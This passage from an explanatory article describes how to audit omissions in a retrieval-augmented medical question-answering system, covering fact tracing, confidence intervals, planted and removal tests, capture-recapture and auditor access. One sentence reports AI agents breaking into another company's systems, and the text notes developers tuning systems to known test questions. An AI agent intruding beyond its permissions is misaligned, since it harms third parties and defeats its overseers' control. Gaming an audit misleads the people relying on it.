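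Feeding the new documents straight back to the generator is riskier because, as Diehl and Lim found, extra documents can make a correct answer wrong as well as fix a wrong one. A system can limit this risk by keeping the original answer unless a new document passes the test of decisiveness. The system still can't recover a trial that is missing from every collection it searches, so at least one of the repeat searches should go outside the product's own index.

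## How is a full omission audit carried out?

A full omission audit counts the required facts that a system's answers leave out, traces each omission to the stage where it occurred, and estimates how much decisive evidence nobody found. Many of the methods come from lawyers, who must hand over relevant documents to the other side in a lawsuit, and systematic reviewers, who screen thousands of abstracts. Both have to defend searches they know are incomplete.

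Searchers are poor judges of how much they have missed. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average, they had found 20%. The results looked good because 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant.

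In an invented example, a hospital has a RAG system that answers its doctors' questions about drugs. Auditors draw 120 questions at random from the system's logs, and experts write an answer key with five required facts per question, or 600 in all. The system's answers include 510 of these facts, so coverage is 85% and 90 facts are missing.

### Tracing the missing facts

A second assessor should first confirm that each fact really is missing. When Leung and colleagues checked 406 answers that their software had marked wrong, they could confirm only 377 as errors.

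The auditors also need records of the original run, including every passage the retriever returned, the context and the answer. They then take these steps for each missing fact:

1. Search the whole collection for a passage that states the fact, using the title of the experts' source and several different wordings. If there is no such passage, record the fact as "not in the collection".
2. If the passage exists, look for it in the retriever's results. If it isn't there, record "not retrieved".
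3. If the retriever found it, look for it in the context. If it isn't there, record "cut before generation".
4. If it is in the context, record "unused".
5. Run the generator again with the missing passage added to the original context and everything else unchanged. If the passage was already there, run the generator with that passage alone. Repeat each run several times, and rerun the original context equally often for comparison.

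Some facts need two passages, such as one that states a dose and another that limits it. For these facts, the auditors record the earliest stage at which either passage went missing.

In the invented audit, the experts have also marked the facts whose absence could do severe harm. The results are:

| Where the system lost the fact | Missing facts | Severe omissions | Stated after the auditors added the passage |
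|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 12 | 3 | 10 |
| In the collection but not retrieved | 38 | 4 | 31 |
| Retrieved but cut before generation | 15 | 1 | 12 |
| In the context but unused | 25 | 1 | Not applicable |
| Total | 90 | 9 | 53 of 65 |

The first three rows contain 65 facts that never reached the generator. In the reruns, the generator stated 53 of them and left out the other 12. It had also omitted 25 facts that were already in its context, so perfect retrieval would raise coverage to about 94% and still leave 37 facts missing. These 37 omissions require repairs to the generator, but without the reruns the audit would have attributed only 25 to it.

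Even 94% may be optimistic, because adding a passage can make the answer omit something it previously included. Extra documents spoiled some correct answers in Diehl and Lim's experiment, so the auditors should score the whole new answer against the key. The comparison runs also matter, because a fact sometimes appears on a second attempt even when nothing has changed.

For each of the 25 unused facts, the developer can rerun the generator with only the passage that contains the fact to help identify the cause. If the fact now appears, the other passages probably crowded it out. If it still doesn't, the generator may be treating it as unimportant, and the developer should check the instructions or the length limit.

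Leung and colleagues' software works through the stages in the opposite order. It first checks whether the generator had enough of the needed passages, then checks whether the reranker dropped any, and finally tries to separate retrieval faults from faults in splitting the documents. Of 161 errors that people attributed to retrieval, the software attributed 40 to the generator. It has no rerun step, which would have tested those 40 directly by adding the missing passages and running the generator again.

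Checking first whether the collection contains the needed documents can save a developer from improving the wrong part of the system. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* looked in MEDLINE for 2,014 trials from published reviews. MEDLINE lacked 558 of them, and the best of three search filters missed 34 of the 1,456 it contained. These filters only select trials by study design, which is easier than finding the answer to a doctor's question, so a RAG system's retriever would probably miss a larger share of the relevant documents in its collection.

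The counts in the table are not failure rates for the stages, because the model may have supplied some of the 510 facts in the answers from memory when they too were absent from the collection or the context. To estimate the survival probabilities described earlier, the auditors would have to trace all 600 facts.

### Reporting severity

Gaps in the collection caused only 12 of the 90 omissions (13%) but three of the nine severe ones. Adding the missing documents might therefore be the most urgent fix, even though the retriever caused three times as many omissions.

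If the nine severe omissions occur in seven answers, the auditors can report that 7 of 120 answers (5.8%) had a severe omission, which describes the risk over the hospital's usual mix of questions. They should also report how many questions made a severe omission possible. If only 48 questions had a required fact whose absence could do severe harm, the system failed on 7 of those 48, or about 15%.

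The report should also list all nine facts, with the possible harm from omitting each one and the stage at which it was lost. Legal practice supports looking beyond the percentages. *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, describes an estimated recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate search. But a search can fail with that score or pass with a lower one, depending on whether the documents it missed are new and important or repeat what the lawyers already have.

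The order also requires a blind check. An expert reviews 3,000 documents without knowing which ones the first review accepted, which it rejected and, if software did the selection, which nobody had read. Experts in an omission audit can likewise grade the severity of all 600 facts without knowing which ones the answers lack. An expert who knows that a fact is missing might exaggerate its importance, or play it down if they work for the vendor.

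### Sampling error

The 120 questions are a sample, so the true omission rate could be higher or lower than 15%. A standard formula that treats the 600 facts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 18%. But facts about the same question aren't independent, because one bad search can miss all five of them.

If each question has $m$ facts and $\rho$ is the correlation between omissions within a question, the variance of the omission rate $p$ over $n$ questions is approximately

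$$\text{Var}(p)=\frac{p(1-p)}{nm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

With $m=5$ and $\rho=0.3$, the variance is 2.2 times what the standard formula gives, and the interval widens to about 11% to 19%.

The auditors don't need to estimate $\rho$ if they use the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole questions. A computer draws 120 questions at random from the original 120, allowing repeats, and keeps all five facts for each one. It calculates the omission rate, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

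The interval depends on how the 90 omissions are spread across answers. It is about 9% to 22% if 18 answers each lack all five facts, but only about 13.5% to 16.5% if 90 answers each lack one. Resampling single facts would give about 12% to 18% in both cases, which is too narrow for the first and too wide for the second.

Repeated runs also have to be grouped by question. Running 120 questions three times each produces 360 answers, but it still tests only 120 questions. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) handled this correctly in *Challenges of Auditing*, where they put 50 patients' questions to several versions of ChatGPT three times each. For measures such as length, they averaged the three runs for each question before making comparisons.

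Small samples leave even more doubt about rare, severe omissions. For the seven affected answers out of 120, the interval is about 3% to 12%. Suppose instead that the audit had found none. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ answers is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 120 answers, the limit is 2.5%. A system that answers 10,000 questions a week could pass the audit and still make 250 severe omissions a week. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers. If assessors notice only 80% of severe omissions, the limit for 120 answers rises to about 3.1%.

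All these intervals are reliable only if the sample resembles the questions people ask. If the auditors took the 120 questions from a textbook, even a narrow interval would be weak evidence of how the system handles questions from the hospital's doctors.

### Planted warnings and deleted documents

An auditor can also test a system by changing its collection. In a planted test, the auditor adds a document with a known warning, asks a question whose answer depends on the warning, and checks whether the answer includes it. An invented warning about an invented drug works well because it can't have been in the model's training data, so if it appears in the answer, it must have come from the planted document. If it doesn't appear, the auditor can use the tracing steps to find where the system lost it.

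Systematic reviewers use a similar method. *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) describes hiding records already known to be relevant among those awaiting screening, to estimate how many of the relevant records screening has found. It calls these estimates statistically sound but points out that someone has to find and label the known records first.

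Suppose the hospital's auditors plant 40 warnings and 28 reach the answers. The success rate is 70%, with an interval of roughly 55% to 82%. That rate applies only to warnings like the planted ones, and a short notice with the drug's name in the title is unusually easy to find. Some planted warnings should therefore use a different name for the drug, appear late in a long document or sit in a separate passage from the dose, because retrievers often miss real warnings of these kinds.

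The auditor should plant false warnings only in a test copy of the system, because a false warning in the hospital's live collection could lead a doctor to stop a useful drug. To test a live system more safely, the auditor can measure how long a real new warning takes to appear in answers after the regulator publishes it.

In a removal test, the auditor deletes a document and asks the same question again. If the answer changes more than it does between ordinary repeat runs, the document was influencing it. The ordinary variation can be large. When Pu and colleagues repeated a question to GPT-5.4 with web search, on average only 17% to 18% of the pages cited in either of two answers were cited in both. A single run before and after the deletion is therefore weak evidence.

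If the answer stays the same, other documents may contain the same fact, the model may have learned it in training, or the system may not have used the document. The auditor can narrow this down by deleting every document that states the fact. If the fact still appears, the model is supplying it from its training, and any citation attached to it is suspect.

Deleting a document also makes room for another, so a change in the answer may come from the replacement. If removing one of five similar articles praising a drug lets the liver warning into the context, the auditor learns that the articles were crowding it out.

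A removal test shows what the answer depends on. It can't find omissions by itself, because deleting a document that the system never used doesn't change the answer. A planted test shows whether the system can pass on a particular kind of evidence.

### Estimating what nobody found

The experts who wrote the key may have missed evidence too. *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* found that meta-analyses missed an average of at least 10% of the studies they should have included, and an average of 16% of the relevant results in the studies they included.

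Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, applied this method to literature searches.

Suppose two independent searches look for decisive documents on the hospital's questions. A keyword search finds 40, a search through the references of recent reviews finds 30, and 24 documents appear in both lists. The keyword search found 24 of the 30 documents in the other list, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all decisive documents, its 40 documents imply a total of 40/0.8, or 50. In general, if the searches find $M$ and $n$ documents with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

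$$\hat N=\frac{Mn}{m}=\frac{40\times30}{24}=50$$

Together the searches found $40+30-24=46$ different documents, so about four remain unseen.

Small samples call for a correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which Spoor and colleagues also give:

$$\hat N=\frac{(M+1)(n+1)}{m+1}-1\qquad \text{Var}(\hat N)=\frac{(M+1)(n+1)(M-m)(n-m)}{(m+1)^2(m+2)}$$

This again gives about 50, with a 95% interval of roughly 44 to 55. The searches have found 46, so between zero and nine documents remain unseen.

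Spoor and colleagues tested the method on diabetes trials published in one journal over about a decade. They compared a MEDLINE search with a hand search and estimated that two of 160 trials were missing from both, with an interval of zero to six. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* reports that a review of the quality of trauma care included 40 articles and missed an estimated three, again with an interval of zero to six.

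These reassuring numbers depend on the searches being independent. Let $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ be the chances that each search finds a given document, and $P(A\cap B)$ the chance that both do. On average, the estimate comes out at about

$$\hat N\approx N\,\frac{P(A)\,P(B)}{P(A\cap B)}$$

If the searches are independent, the fraction is 1 and the estimate is right. If they tend to find the same documents, their results overlap more than those of independent searches would, so the estimate is too low.

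If both searches miss the same documents, the estimate can be far too low, and the results won't show it. Suppose there are 80 decisive documents, but 30 of them are warnings that neither search can find. Of the other 50, the keyword search finds 80% and the reference search finds 60%, independently. They find 40 and 30 documents with 24 in common, as before. The estimate is still 50, but the searches have missed 34 documents instead of four.

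The interval doesn't help either, since it covers only chance variation. An auditor can reduce the problem by adding a third search that works differently, such as asking specialists or going through regulators' notices. If this search finds several decisive documents that are in neither list, the estimate of four was wrong. Spoor and colleagues also mention statistical models that allow for dependence between searches, but no model can estimate the number of documents that every search is certain to miss.

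### Reading a sample of the discarded documents

Lawyers use another check that doesn't depend on a second search. They review a random sample of the documents that a search rejected (the "null set") to estimate what share of them are relevant ("elusion"). In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), a dispute over the price of a drug, the plaintiffs wanted the manufacturer to check its null set this way. The manufacturer objected to the cost but gave no evidence of it, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois decided that the check was reasonable.

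The plaintiffs proposed a sample with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error, which requires about 2,400 documents. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), this calculation led to an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399 in legal searches. A 2% margin is far too wide for rare evidence, since 2% of 100,000 discarded documents is 2,000 documents.

When the sample contains no relevant documents, the limit used for severe omissions works better. If an auditor reads 1,000 discarded documents and finds none relevant, up to about 0.3% of the pool could still be relevant, which is 300 documents in a pool of 100,000.

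Whether 300 unseen decisive documents is a lot depends on how many the searches found. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, warn that recall can be low even when relevant documents make up a small share of a large pool. With 46 found and 300 unseen, recall would be only 13%.

Their method tests recall directly. Suppose the auditors want to show that they have found at least 90% of the decisive documents. With 46 found, recall would be below 90% if six or more remained in the pool. If $K$ relevant documents remain among $N$ discarded ones, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none of them is approximately

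$$P(\text{none})\approx\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^K$$

For $K=6$ and $N=100{,}000$, this falls below 5% only when the auditors read about 39,000 documents. A sample of 1,000 would have a 4% chance of including at least one of the four unseen documents estimated by capture-recapture. A random sample can reveal a search that has failed badly, but it can't confirm that only a few documents are missing.

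Repke and colleagues tested 15 rules for deciding when to stop screening, using simulations based on 81 sets of screened records. They found that only Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's rule reliably reached its recall target, though it tended to stop later than necessary. Müller-Hansen co-wrote both papers, but Repke and colleagues have published their testing software, so others can check the result.

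An auditor with limited time can draw part of the sample from documents just below the retriever's cut-off, where relevant ones are more common, and the rest from further down the ranking, since a warning that matches the question poorly could be anywhere. The auditor has to calculate a separate limit for each part, because finding nothing just below the cut-off is weak evidence about the other documents.

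### Who can audit a deployed system

How much of this an auditor can do depends on access:

| What the auditor can use | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Answers and citations | Count missing facts and grade their severity |
| Also the retriever's results and the context | Separate facts lost before or during retrieval from facts lost later |
| Also the full collection | Find gaps in the collection and sample discarded documents |
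| Also a working test copy | Rerun answers, plant warnings and delete documents |

The hospital in the example could do all of this if it runs the system itself. If it buys access from a vendor, it may get only the answers and citations. A contract that requires the vendor to keep retrieval logs and provide a test copy of the system would allow a full audit.

Users, researchers and vendors each have only part of the information. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often observe behavior that controlled tests don't produce. Vendors' commercial interest in a good result is a reason for someone else to choose the questions and write the answer key.

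Many outside researchers query a model through its programming interface (API) instead of the chat product that people use, because copying answers from a chat window takes too long. When Pu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 the same questions both ways, the overlap in cited pages was 10.9%, compared with 17% to 18% between repeat runs through the same route. The medical content differed much less. For diagnoses, tests and other clinical concepts, overlap was 0.59 between the two routes and 0.62 within each. An API audit may therefore show fairly well which topics the answers cover but misrepresent which sources the consumer product retrieves. The study didn't check whether any of the missing concepts were decisive.

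Testing the chat window itself has other problems. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to evaluate health chatbots under ordinary conditions and ran into limits on the number of questions, software that blocks automated visitors, and terms of service that restrict large-scale testing. They propose a "safe harbor", a promise by companies not to punish researchers who test products responsibly.

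Companies often refuse deeper access to protect trade secrets and private data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe an outside investigation at OpenAI after its agents had broken into another company's systems. Three researchers had six days in OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

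Goyal and colleagues also measured how far more data or computing power could make up for limited access to a model. Data and computing power mattered more than access for estimating unfair treatment of two groups, but access to the model's internal workings was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false response. They didn't test omission audits, but a similar trade-off probably applies. Asking more questions makes the estimated omission rate more precise, but an auditor still needs the retrieval logs to tell whether the retriever or the generator lost a warning. These logs reveal much less about a company's technology than the model does.

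Harm from a chatbot's health advice is hard to study even after it happens, because the answer leaves no record outside the platform. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors couldn't retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what answer he had received. By contrast, doctors usually note their advice in the patient's chart, and a harmful drug can be reported to the regulator.

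Many users can save or copy their own conversations, but a saved answer doesn't show which documents the system retrieved and discarded. Users are also less likely to complain about omissions than about false statements, because they may never learn that anything was missing.

DeVerna and colleagues propose giving users a right to their own health conversations with AI systems, collecting and investigating reports of harm as regulators do for drugs, and giving independent researchers continuing access to deployed systems. For omissions, the records would also have to include the retrieved passages and the version of the collection. Without these, an investigator could establish that a warning was missing but not why. The records would contain very private information, so rules would have to limit who can use them. DeVerna and colleagues also warn that a legal right may not be enough, since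 large platforms in the European Union have fallen well short of providing the access already required of them.

### When to repeat the audit

An audit describes only one version of a system, so the operator should repeat it after changing the generator, its instructions, the embedding model, the way documents are split or the number of passages in the context. The operator should also repeat it after a large update to the collection, because new documents can push old ones below the retrieval cut-off.

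Vendors may also change a product without telling anyone. Gorijavolu and colleagues want health chatbots to display a stable version identifier, so that researchers know which system they tested. Without one, the operator should repeat at least part of the audit on a fixed schedule, because results from an earlier version may not apply to the current one. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.3's answers were easier to read in ChatGPT than through the API, but the reverse was true for GPT-5.4.

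Between full audits, the operator could run a smaller test after each update, using the same 120 questions and the questions for the planted warnings. Repeating the questions makes a change easier to detect because their difficulty doesn't vary between tests. But developers may gradually tune the system to those questions, so each full audit also needs questions they haven't seen.

Testing repeatedly until the system passes gives too favorable a result. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) proves this for legal searches that stop as soon as a sample suggests they have found enough. In the simplest example, every document is relevant and the goal is to find half. With a sample of 10 documents, the search stops when it has found five of them, but by then it has found, on average, only about 45% of the collection.

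If an inadequate system has a 10% chance of passing an audit by luck, a developer who tests it on five fresh samples has a 41% chance of at least one pass. The operator should fix the sample size and the pass mark in advance, and report every attempt. Systematic reviewers often fail to report similar details. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews in which software had excluded records that no person had read, and 57 didn't state the rule for when to stop screening.

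The evidence can also change while the system stays the same. When a regulator issues a new warning or a major trial reverses earlier advice, the experts should immediately update the key for the affected questions. The operator can then put those questions to the system the same day to check whether its answers include the new evidence.
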